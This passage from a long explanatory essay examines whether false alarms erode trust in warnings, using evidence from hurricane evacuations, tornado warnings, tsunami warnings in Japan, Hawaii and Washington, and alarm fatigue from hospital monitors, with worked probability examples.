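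The comparison could miss a cry-wolf effect of a few percentage points, which would be within the sampling error. More South Carolinians also heard a mandatory order for Fran than for Bertha (44% against 29%), and the increase was smaller in North Carolina, which could have masked a fall in trust. But among South Carolinians who heard a mandatory order, the share who obeyed it rose from 56% for Bertha to 70% for Fran. When Baker asked people why they had stayed for Fran, fewer than 10% mentioned having left unnecessarily in the past.

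The false alarms may have done more harm to officials' reputation. Only 6–8% of the people Dow and Cutter interviewed called the governor's office a reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel, and Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility. But the survey has no figures from before Bertha, so officials may never have had that credibility. People also followed officials' advice while rating it poorly. Among Baker's South Carolina evacuees, 48% said they left for Fran partly because of advice or orders from elected officials, the most common reason given.

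South Carolinians had good reason to keep trusting forecasters after Bertha. At one point the hurricane warning for Fran covered the coast from Brunswick, Georgia, to Cape Lookout, North Carolina. A hurricane's centre comes ashore in only one place, so most people under such a warning will escape the worst of the storm even when the forecast is good. A single false alarm should therefore lower trust very little, as with the careful lookout.

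### Repeated evacuations in Florida

Hurricane Helene struck Florida in September 2024, and Hurricane Milton struck thirteen days later. *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County* (Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,300 residents of the county, which is on the Gulf coast. The survey found that 67.5% had stayed home for Helene, but only 28.8% for Milton. Of those who stayed for Helene, 84.9% reportedly left for Milton, though this figure apparently counts only people under orders to leave.

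This is weak evidence against evacuation fatigue, though sometimes cited as such, because Helene was not a false alarm. The storm killed twelve people in the county, and many residents who had stayed told Dunn and colleagues about flooding they had not expected. Before Helene, 33.7% of respondents expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community, compared with 78.6% before Milton. The mandatory orders for Milton also covered more of the county. The survey therefore measures how people respond to a warning after an accurate one, and only roughly, since three-quarters of the respondents were women and over 90% were white.

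Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* describes research that used phone records, which don't depend on people's memories. Travel out of the affected region rose by 29% in the three days before Milton, but by only 5% before Helene. These figures come from different places, and Helene mainly affected inland areas, where people have less experience of evacuating, so the gap doesn't show that the same people changed their minds.

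Evidence for fatigue after false alarms is mostly anecdotal. In *Hurricane fatigue*, a report by the Florida television station WKMG, psychologist Wendy Rice suggests that people who come through several storms unharmed can start to feel invincible, and that years of urgent warnings can make people less responsive. She may be right, but the report includes no data on how many people this affects.

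A false alarm can also reduce the response to the next warning more simply, by showing people how hard it is to evacuate. Fortune's *3 big reasons people defy hurricane evacuation orders and stay behind* (2024) says people need a car, petrol, somewhere to stay and time off work, among other things, and describes the traffic jams of 1999, when 2 million Floridians tried to flee Hurricane Floyd. Hilton Head has only one road out, and Dow reports that a jam there during Bertha led some people to delay leaving until they no longer needed to go. A family that has spent a night in such a jam may trust the next forecast completely and still decide to stay. In the cost-loss rule, their C has gone up, so the probability of disaster must be higher before leaving is worthwhile.

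### Tornado false alarms and deaths

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, put the national ratio at 75%, and Trainor and colleagues put it at 74%. The ratio has fallen somewhat since 2012 as forecasters have tried harder to avoid false alarms, but the share of tornadoes they warn about in advance has fallen too.

If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in places where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Most tornadoes kill nobody, so the analysis needs a method suited to counts with many zeros. Simmons, in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, describes using a Poisson regression for deaths, which has the form

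expected deaths = exp(b × false alarm ratio + effects of the controls)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and b is estimated from the data, so raising the ratio by a fixed amount multiplies expected deaths by a fixed factor. Injuries vary more than a Poisson model allows, so Simmons used the related negative binomial model for them.

The controls are meant to separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that makes a tornado deadly. They include the tornado's strength, path length, time of day and month. They also include economic and demographic facts about the counties it crossed, whether a warning was in force, and how far ahead the warning came. The false alarm ratio covers recent warnings in the local area.

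Simmons and Sutter found that increasing the false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation (a typical difference between one area and another) raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, depending on how the ratio was defined. In later slides, Simmons gives smaller increases of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries, and reports that the effect was statistically significant under all six definitions tried. Tornadoes kill around 60 Americans a year, so a 10% increase would be about six more deaths.

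These results suggest a cry-wolf effect, but the study did not measure whether people took shelter. A local forecast office with poor radar coverage, for example, might issue more false alarms and also describe real tornadoes less precisely. More people would then die there even if everyone took every warning seriously.

A rough calculation shows how much behaviour would have to change to explain the deaths. Simmons estimates that an ideal warning halves the number of deaths, and that 45.5% of tornadoes in 2000–2004 came with five minutes' warning or less, or with none. Suppose that warnings did nothing for those tornadoes, that the other 54.5% had ideal warnings, and that the benefit of a warning is proportional to the number of people who respond. If all the tornadoes would have been equally deadly without warnings, the death toll with warnings is

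0.455 + 0.545 × 0.5 = 0.73

of what it would otherwise have been. To raise this toll by 10%, about 27% of the people who now respond would have to stop responding. To raise it by 29%, about 77% would have to stop. It is plausible that a somewhat worse record of false alarms costs the Weather Service a quarter of its response, but hard to believe that it costs three-quarters. The larger estimates probably include something besides the cry-wolf effect.

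### What people remember doing

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a survey study, found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. How accurate people thought the warnings were depended partly on the actual record of warnings and tornadoes where they lived. A conference paper of the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched to official warning records.

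Most people imagine the cry-wolf effect as a chain in which false alarms change what people think of the warnings, which changes their trust, which changes their response. An effect that passes through several steps can be very weak by the end. If each of these three links were a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else connected the factors, the correlation between false alarms and response would be 0.3³, or about 0.03.

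Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of one of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, asked what they had done, and compared their answers with the false alarm ratio in each county over three years. When the county's ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

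People didn't seem to know the false alarm ratio in their area. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the counties had a ratio above 50%. After controlling for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the actual ratio didn't predict people's estimates of it, and that those estimates didn't predict whether people acted.

Lim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a much larger sample and didn't find it. They surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was 87–88%. The correlation between the guesses and the true percentages was about 0.01. The true percentage also didn't predict whether people had taken protective action.

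People who guessed a *higher* false alarm ratio were slightly more likely to have acted, which Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. If so, convincing people that false alarms are common wouldn't make them more careful.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two surveys. Trainor and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of acting by 18%. Lim and colleagues found that the same increase raised the odds by 3–6%, and their 95% margin of error allows a fall of at most about 6%. At least one of the surveys must be measuring something other than the effect of false alarms on ordinary residents.

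Trainor and colleagues' result is less certain than a sample of 804 suggests. Everyone in a county had the same false alarm ratio and was responding to the same storm, so the study in effect compares 17 counties. If the correlation between responses within a county was just 0.05, the formula for the effective number gives about 14 independent interviews per county instead of the average of 47, and about 240 for the whole sample. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about this finding.

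Their measure of the false alarm ratio may also have produced some of the effect, because it included the year of the storm they were asking about. A tornado that hit a county lowered that county's ratio, and residents may have sheltered because they could see or hear it coming. In two of the 17 counties the event was a false alarm, which raised the ratio, and residents there had less reason to shelter. Sheltering would then be rarer in counties with high ratios even if past false alarms had no influence on residents.

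Lim and colleagues' study has different problems. Respondents reported what they did during a past tornado, which could have been years earlier, so they may have misremembered. Some may have been recalling events from before most of the false alarms in their county's record. Errors like these tend to hide a real effect. False alarm rates also varied less between counties than one would like, since about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been a false alarm.

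The Weather Service changed how it issues warnings between the period covered by the casualty data and the surveys. Until October 2007 it warned whole counties. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* explains that the agency then switched to smaller areas based on the storm's path, which were expected to reduce the area under warning by 70–75%. Under the old system, a tornado at one end of a large county counted as a hit for the whole county, including people at the other end who saw nothing. Residents therefore experienced more false alarms than the official ratio included, and they spent far more time under warnings than they did after the switch. False alarms could have led to deaths in 1986–2004 and mattered less to the people who answered the later surveys.

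The smaller warning areas may also explain why people guess the false-alarm ratio so poorly. The counties in Lim and colleagues' study had about 12.6 tornado warnings each over five years, or 2.5 a year. If each warning covered 25–30% of a county, a given house would have been warned less than once a year. That is too few warnings for anyone to tell a ratio of 75% from one of 90%, even with careful notes.

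It is harder to explain how false alarms could change behaviour without changing what people think about false alarms. People might learn from their neighbours to ignore sirens, or local broadcasters who have seen many warnings fail might sound less urgent. Neither survey tested these possibilities. The apparent effect may also just reflect unmeasured differences between places. The best way to rule those out is an experiment like LeClerc and Joslyn's, in which the researchers set the false alarm ratio.

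How closely the studies measured real behaviour doesn't clearly explain their different results either. Deaths, a real outcome, rise with false alarms. The hypothetical responses in Ripberger and colleagues' study also suggest an effect, but the remembered actions in Lim and colleagues' study and Baker's interviews about real evacuations don't. Tornado false alarms probably cause a small cry-wolf effect, closer to Simmons's later estimate than to the top of the earlier range, but the evidence is also compatible with no effect under the current system of smaller warning areas.

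### What near misses do to trust

A near miss is a false alarm in which the event happens close by, as when Bertha and Fran struck a neighboring state. Official statistics usually count near misses as ordinary false alarms, but they are very different as evidence about the forecaster.

The village lookout shows how large the difference can be. A cry is a false alarm 73% of the time if he is careful and 98% of the time if he is a faker. Suppose that a wolf passes within sight of the village in 80% of the careful lookout's false alarms, but in only 5% of the faker's. The probability that a cry ends in a near miss is then

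- 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.58 if he is careful
- 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.05 if he is a faker

A near miss multiplies the odds that he is careful by about 12. A false alarm with no wolf anywhere has a probability of 0.15 if he is careful and 0.93 if he is a faker, so it multiplies the odds that he is a faker by about 6. Villagers who record only whether a wolf attacked count both as failures and can't tell them apart.

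Many people seem to draw a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. It isn't clear how this distinction affects trust. People who saw false alarms as reasonable mistakes also tended to think they were rarer, but this relationship reversed once the analysis included other factors.

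People don't particularly resent false alarms. Lim and colleagues found that respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, with no significant change in anger. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. These answers are weak evidence of what people will do, because it is easier to promise to follow directions than to follow them, but they don't suggest that the public feels cheated.

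Near misses may distort people's sense of their own danger more than they reduce trust in warnings. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they hadn't acted on a warning, 868 chose a previous experience that suggested they weren't in danger, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. Someone who has stayed home through three hurricanes may think the forecasts were excellent and still conclude that the house is safe. That conclusion could be badly wrong if all three storms came ashore somewhere else, because the house has never been through the conditions in the warning.

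### What residents should believe

The surveys suggest that residents of the Southeast trust tornado warnings too much. They think about 61% of local warnings are followed by a tornado, but the true figure for their counties averages 12–13%. A cry-wolf effect that lowered their estimate would make it more accurate, up to a point. Residents would still be wrong to stop sheltering, because a few minutes in a bathroom is a small inconvenience compared with losing a life.

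Fewer false alarms could therefore save lives without making anyone's beliefs more accurate, if people respond to habit or annoyance rather than the odds. Lim and colleagues recommend that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it. But Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, so the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

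Past tornado warnings are an unusually good guide to how much a resident should believe the next one, because the same agency issues them all, with much the same radar, training and rules. In the terms of the worked example with ten forecasters, c is close to 1, and there are thousands of past warnings to learn from. The agency's record can still go out of date, because its methods change. Doppler radar, which the Weather Service installed across the country in the 1990s, improved its warnings, so a long list of false alarms from 1985 is weaker evidence about a warning today than a short list from last year.

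## Tsunami warnings in Japan and around the Pacific

Americans can judge their Weather Service by thousands of past tornado warnings, but large tsunamis are so rare that someone living by the sea may hear warnings for decades without seeing one. Tohoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island, had three large tsunamis in the 115 years before 2011. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9.0 earthquake off its coast caused a fourth, and the disaster left more than 18,500 people dead or missing. False alarms in the preceding years probably contributed to the toll, as did power cuts, faith in sea walls, and a first warning that badly underestimated the height of the waves.

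### Alarms before 2011

In the four years before the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued 15 tsunami warnings or alerts for various parts of the country. The waves that followed were often small or negligible. In *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities inflicted by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013) think that these frequent and overstated warnings gave residents a false sense of security.

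In 2010, after an earthquake in Chile, the agency issued a "major tsunami" warning, which meant waves of at least 3 metres. The waves that reached the Tohoku cities of Kesennuma and Natori were about half a metre high. A tsunami arrived, so the warning was wrong only about its size. For *Tsunami evacuation* (2012), Fraser, Leonard and colleagues interviewed disaster officials in seven towns and cities in October 2011. The officials in Kesennuma and Natori believed that the 2010 warning had made residents complacent. They didn't blame a lower-level alert issued on 9 March 2011, two days before the disaster.

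The officials may be right, but many people were already ignoring tsunami risk before any of these alarms. After a strong offshore earthquake in 2003, almost 86% of Kesennuma's residents did not evacuate. In 2010, 53.9% of people surveyed evacuated in the parts of Sendai under the Chilean warning. These figures come from different cities and kinds of earthquake, so they can't show whether evacuation rates were falling.

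### Why the first warning was too low

Tsunamis can reach the Japanese coast within minutes, so the agency aims to warn people within three minutes of an earthquake. On 11 March it met that target. At 14:49 it forecast waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. This warning counts as a miss because the forecast heights were far too low. Most of the towns that Ando and colleagues later visited, nearly all of them in Iwate, had waves of 10 to 20 metres.

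The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster caused by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (2013) explains why the quick estimate of magnitude was too low. The estimate uses shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. Earthquakes above magnitude 8 produce more slow shaking than smaller ones but about the same amount of fast shaking, so the quick method underestimates them. It gave 7.9 for the 2011 earthquake, which was 9.0 and released about 45 times as much energy as a 7.9 would. A more accurate method takes around 15 minutes, but the shaking had overwhelmed most of the instruments that method needs.

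The agency raised its forecasts at 15:14, after a buoy off the coast recorded a sudden rise in sea level, and again at 15:30. By then the waves were already striking some towns, and many people could not receive the news because they had no electricity. Pressure gauges further out to sea had registered a 5-metre wave by 15:00, but the agency had no procedure for using them to update a warning.

Nobody at the agency questioned the 7.9 estimate, because researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. Government forecasters had estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude-7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. Officials had also assumed that the next earthquake would resemble those of the past 400 years when they drew hazard maps and chose evacuation sites.

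In the city of Kamaishi, the president of an ironworks sent his employees home because he had heard the forecast of a 3-metre tsunami and knew that a huge breakwater protected the bay. The tsunami there reached 10 metres. The forecast, the maps and the breakwater seemed to confirm one another, but all of them depended on the earthquake being no worse than those in recent history, so together they amounted to close to one independent piece of evidence. A shared flaw can make reassurance look stronger than it is, just as it can with warnings.

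### What survivors gave as their reasons

Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors in shelters and homes in six cities in April and June 2011. Most interviews lasted about half an hour. The researchers wrote their 25 questions after the interviews and took the answers from the transcripts, so a survivor who didn't mention something may still have been influenced by it. They also warn that the sample is too small to represent the whole disaster area.

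About 40% of the survivors never received the official warning, mostly because power and communications failed. But 97% said the shaking was the strongest and longest they had ever felt. High ground was usually 5 to 20 minutes away on foot, and the large waves took 30 to 40 minutes to arrive, so most people who left immediately had time to escape.

Even so, 103 of the 150 didn't leave immediately. When explaining why, 47 said they had expected a small tsunami and 40 had gone to check on family or neighbours. Another 19 thought they were already high enough, and 11 thought the water wouldn't reach them. Fifty-two people explained why they had expected a small wave or little effect, and each could give up to two reasons:

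| Reason for expecting a small tsunami | People (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Experience of the 1960 tsunami | 27 |
| Repeated earlier warnings | 22 |
| Nearby breakwaters | 17 |
| Other tsunamis | 5 |
| The warning issued that day | 4 |

The most common reason was experience of a real tsunami, not false alarms. The 1960 tsunami, which crossed the Pacific from Chile, killed 110 people on the Tohoku coast, but some residents remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool, and assumed that the next tsunami would be similar.

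### How much harm the false alarms did

Of the 103 people who delayed, 22 (21%) mentioned earlier warnings, but some of them also gave another reason and might have delayed anyway. Earlier warnings were 22 of the 75 reasons for expecting a small wave, and that expectation was 47 of the 138 reasons for delay. If every reason counts equally, earlier warnings account for about 10% of the delay (22/75 × 47/138). False alarms therefore explain perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the delay among these survivors.

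Delay was very dangerous in the city of Rikuzentakata, where 42 of 147 people who didn't evacuate immediately died, compared with 1 of 33 who did, according to figures cited by Fraser and colleagues. If 10–20% of the 147 had left at once and faced the lower risk, deaths in that group would have fallen by roughly 9–18%.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Researchers could interview only survivors, and those who died may have been more complacent. On the other hand, about 65% of those who died were 65 or older, and some of them couldn't have moved quickly whatever they believed. Others died after evacuating to official shelters that flooded.

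The effects of the blackouts and the false alarms can be separated, because someone who never received the warning can't have dismissed it, though earlier alarms might still have led him to expect a small wave after the shaking. The effect of the understated forecast is harder to assess. Only four people gave it as a reason for expecting a small wave. But when Ando and colleagues asked some survivors what they would have done if the first warning had said 10–15 metres, 30 said they would have left immediately, though that is easy to say afterwards. Still, an official of the agency admitted that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation", as Cyranoski reported in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*.

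The low forecast probably made the earlier false alarms more harmful. Suppose a resident of Iwate had concluded from the Chilean warning that actual waves reach about a sixth of the forecast height. On hearing "3 metres", he would have expected half a metre and stayed to tidy up. If the agency had correctly forecast 15 metres, he would have expected 2.5 metres, and most people would go uphill to escape a wave that high.

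In other places the low forecast alone was enough to delay evacuation. The town of Tarō had a 10-metre sea wall, and some residents thought it would easily stop a 3-metre wave, so they could have stayed even if they trusted the agency completely.

Some people also decided too early that the warning was a false alarm. In Ishinomaki, people who had reached high ground went back down when the forecast arrival time passed without a wave. The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the forecast time, and some of them died.

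It was unreasonable for anyone who had felt the 2011 earthquake to discount the warning. The 2010 warning followed an earthquake on the other side of the Pacific, but in 2011 the ground shook violently for minutes. Residents could assess that evidence for themselves, regardless of the agency's record. Fraser and colleagues found that people nevertheless seemed to treat the two threats alike.

### What Japan changed in 2013

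The agency introduced a new system on 7 March 2013. It still issues a warning within about three minutes, but it assumes the largest earthquake that could plausibly occur in the area if its quick estimate of magnitude may be too low, as with earthquakes of around magnitude 8 or more. In those cases, the first warning describes the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high" and gives no height in metres. It may also compare the tsunami to that of 2011. The agency gives estimated heights about 15 minutes later, when it has better measurements.

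The agency dropped the numbers because they implied more precision than it had. It chose to assume the worst because a power failure may prevent a later correction from reaching people. The cost-loss rule supports this choice, since a needless walk uphill does far less harm than a death.

Experts disagreed about leaving out the heights. Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami specialist who worked on the draft, told Cyranoski that it was a good idea for the biggest earthquakes, though he compared the broad categories to going back 20 years. Koji Fujima, who studies how tsunamis travel, objected that people told only to expect a "huge" wave can't tell whether it will overtop their defences or where they would be safe. He preferred to wait a little longer for a better forecast. A height estimate could help people choose between two hills, but it matters much less to someone on a beach, who has to leave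 either way.

The agency also no longer reports the exact height of small early waves while a serious warning is in force, and says only that it is observing a tsunami. In 2011 it announced a first wave of 0.2 metres in one place, which may have persuaded some people that the danger was minor.

The agency reduced its height categories from eight to five and now announces the top of each range, which could make false alarms worse. An estimate of 1.2 metres, for example, becomes a forecast of 3 metres. This will produce more overstated forecasts after ordinary earthquakes, and Ando and colleagues think forecasts of that kind made people complacent. Assuming the worst after giant earthquakes does much less harm because they are so rare.

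### Sirens in Hilo in 1960

The 1960 tsunami reached Hilo, Hawaii, before it reached Japan, and killed 61 people there even though sirens had sounded more than four hours before the destructive wave. Roy Lachman, William Bonk and Maurice Tatsuoka surveyed 327 people from the affected areas and published their results in *Science* in 1961. The Association for Psychological Science's *Lost in Translation*, in which Lachman looks back on the work, reports that 95% had heard the siren but 60% stayed.

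Lachman doesn't attribute this to false alarms. Almost everyone said they knew what the siren meant, but their responses varied so much that the researchers looked up its official meaning. The telephone book called it an "alert" and gave no instructions. Of 294 people who described their response, 131 waited for more information, 94 left and 44 carried on as normal. If most had thought the siren was a false alarm, we would expect more to have carried on as normal and fewer to have waited.

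News from Tahiti misled some people in Hawaii. They heard that the sea had risen only three feet there, concluded that they were safe and went to bed. A seismologist would have known that waves could be far higher in Hawaii, and the wave at Hilo was 35 feet high. Half a century later, Japan's announcement of a 0.2-metre wave may have misled people in the same way.

False alarms played some part. Laura Yuen Chock, who lived in Hilo, recalled in an oral history that she took her parents to her home after the siren, then drove them back at about 11 p.m. because her father was sure it was another false alarm. Deccan Herald reports that other residents had similar doubts after recent warnings. Neither account shows how common such doubts were.

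According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the Pacific warning system correctly predicted when tsunamis would reach Hawaii in 1952, 1957, 1960 and 1964. A Hilo resident who had seen little damage in the 1950s could have doubted that the next tsunami would be large, but had good reason to believe a warning that it was coming.

Experience of a real disaster affected people more clearly, though not always for the better. According to Ke Ola Magazine (2022), people in Keaukaha who had seen the destruction of the 1946 tsunami left immediately in 1960. But the 1946 tsunami had done little damage on the nearby Waiakea peninsula, and the US Geological Survey says this led people to stay there in 1960. They took one lucky escape as evidence that the place was safe, like people who stay home for hurricanes because earlier ones missed them.

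A special committee of the state legislature blamed the siren system for the deaths and found that some people hadn't known what the signal meant, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. A much later survey, *Tsunami Warnings*, found that only 13% of people in Hawaii understood the siren signal.

### Kamchatka in 2025 and Washington in 2026

In July 2025 a magnitude-8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Hawaii cleared its main evacuation zone with no reported evacuation deaths, according to Island Security Policy Institute's *World Tsunami Awareness Day* (2026). The waves that arrived did little damage, but people should lower their trust in the forecasters only slightly, because an earthquake that large can send destructive waves across an ocean and was good reason for a warning.

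On 29 November 2026, Washington State's Emergency Management Division set off sirens along the coast, telling people to move to higher ground at once, although there was no threat. A magnitude-7.4 earthquake had struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for that area but not for Washington. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that the division's staff acted on the Alaskan warning before they had fully understood it. A city councillor in the coastal town of Ilwaco worried that residents would no longer trust the system.

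They do have reason to trust the siren's operators less. A siren is useful only if forecasters judge the danger correctly and operators relay that judgement accurately. The Kamchatka warning is weak evidence that the forecasts are unreliable, but the Washington error is stronger evidence that the operators are.

Suppose a resident thinks that 95% of sirens follow a real warning for her coast, and that 10% of real warnings bring a dangerous wave. When a siren sounds, she should put the chance of a dangerous wave at 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. If the Washington error lowers her first estimate to 75%, that chance falls to 7.5%. If a small tsunami like Kamchatka's instead lowers her second estimate to 9%, the chance falls to 8.6%.

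The larger discount is also easier to remove. If she checks the Weather Service's own message and finds a warning for her coast, the operators' mistake no longer matters and her credence rises to 10%. Checking can't remove her doubts about the forecasts, so in the Kamchatka case she would reach only 9%. She has time to check when the earthquake is as far away as Alaska. After strong shaking at home, a wave could arrive in as little as 20 minutes, so she should leave without waiting for a siren or a message.

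Like the hurricane traffic jams, both evacuations may put people off leaving again, even if they believe the next warning. Honolulu's official review of the 2025 warning found that 92% of vehicle trips on Oahu were unnecessary. In Ocean Shores, Washington, traffic came to a standstill, and a resident told KIRO 7 that she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over spots on the road (*False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026).

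### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

A tsunami service can be very good and still give many residents only false alarms. Suppose an invented town gets one warning a year and a large tsunami about every 38 years, the average for Tohoku over those 115 years. Even if the service warns of every large tsunami, 37 of its 38 warnings (97%) will be false alarms. If large tsunamis come at random, about 46% of residents who stay for 30 years will never see one.

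Suppose that a resident can't tell this good service from a useless one that issues warnings at random. Almost all of the useless service's warnings are false, as are 37 in 38 of the good one's, so each false alarm multiplies the odds that the service is useless by only 1.027. Thirty in a row multiply them by about 2.2. If he started at even odds, he should now be 69% sure that the service is useless, and the probability he gives to a large tsunami at the next warning should have fallen from 1.3% to 0.8%.

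That is a large relative drop, but it shouldn't change what he does. A 0.8% chance is still high enough to justify a 20-minute walk if staying could kill him. A single correct warning would also outweigh all his false alarms, though he may not survive to use that evidence. A random warning has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of falling on the day of a large tsunami, compared with 1 in 38 for a warning from the good service, so one correct warning multiplies the odds that the service is good by nearly 370.

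He could try to learn from smaller tsunamis, which are more common, by comparing forecast heights with real ones. In Tohoku this would have misled him. The agency tended to overstate small tsunamis, but its quick method understated giant earthquakes, so its forecast for the giant tsunami was too low. His c, the chance that the old record applies to the new warning, should have been much lower for a giant earthquake than for an ordinary one.

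A tsunami in 869 left traces more than 4 kilometres inland, about as far as the water reached in the same area in 2011. Planners knew of it before 2011 but treated it as an outlier. Residents could follow the rule of running uphill whenever the ground shakes hard or for a long time, which requires no trust in forecasts. Schools in Kamaishi had taught children about tsunamis since 2005 and trained them to judge the danger as it developed. On 11 March 2011, the pupils of two schools in the Unosumai district left their buildings and moved further uphill several times as the water rose, and all of them escaped.

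## Patient monitor alarms in hospitals

An intensive care nurse with two patients may hear a monitor alarm every four minutes, compared with the one tsunami warning a year that a resident of the invented coastal town hears. Nearly all of the monitor alarms need no action, and hospitals call the slow or missing responses that follow "alarm fatigue". The term covers both nurses who have correctly learned that most alarms mean little and nurses who are worn out by the constant interruption but haven't changed their beliefs about the alarms.

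### What makes a monitor sound

A bedside monitor takes readings from sensors such as electrodes on the chest and a clip that measures blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, such as a heart rate above 130. It also sounds when its software detects a dangerous pattern in the heart's electrical trace, such as no heartbeat for five or six seconds.

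Some of these alarms are false. A patient brushing his teeth shakes the electrodes, which can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Other alarms are true but unimportant, such as when the heart races only for a moment and nobody needs to do anything. Better sensors and software can remove false alarms, but to remove the unimportant ones, a hospital has to decide which real events should no longer set off an alarm.

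Manufacturers deliberately make alarms easy to trigger, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a study of hospital alarm records. The cost-loss rule explains this choice, since checking on a patient takes about a minute, while an unnoticed cardiac arrest is usually fatal.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

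A single patient produced 5,725 of those 12,671 alarms. Most of the electrodes picked up this patient's heartbeat only faintly, so the software kept missing beats and reporting that the heart had slowed or paused. Thousands of false alarms with one cause are weak evidence about monitors in general, just as nine forecasters who copy each other count as one. But even if all 5,725 were false, 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

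The false alarm ratio also depended on the type of alarm. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. A nurse who used the average ratio to judge every alarm would trust ventricular fibrillation alarms far too little.

Extra heartbeats caused the largest group of true but unimportant alarms, a third of the total. Doctors in the 1960s thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs, so manufacturers built alarms to detect them. In 1989 a large trial showed that patients given the drugs died more often than those given a placebo. Monitors continued to detect the beats after doctors stopped treating them.

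Drew and colleagues' figures also show that a higher threshold would delay the response to real emergencies. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, only if it causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds. Apart from those of one patient whose implanted device stopped every episode, there were 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were cardiac arrests. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding, staff would have heard 156 fewer alarms, but the response to every arrest would have been delayed by half a minute. A 10-second wait would still have removed 85% of the alarms.

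In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven electrical signals that the monitor recorded. Software that checked all seven signals could probably have avoided most of these false alarms without missing more cardiac arrests.

### Nurses on video

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in their rooms at a children's hospital. They called an alarm actionable if it was true and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 13% of alarms about the children's condition were actionable, compared with 1% on an ordinary ward.

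The researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door after each of 647 potentially serious alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they also counted how many alarms the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours that needed no action.

| Alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action | Intensive care, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, observed median (minutes) |
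|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

The modelled response times double or triple from the quietest rooms to the noisiest, but the observed medians on the ward don't. Nurses responded to half of the alarms in the noisiest rooms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest. The slowdown came from the other half, with a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest rooms going unanswered for almost an hour, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest.

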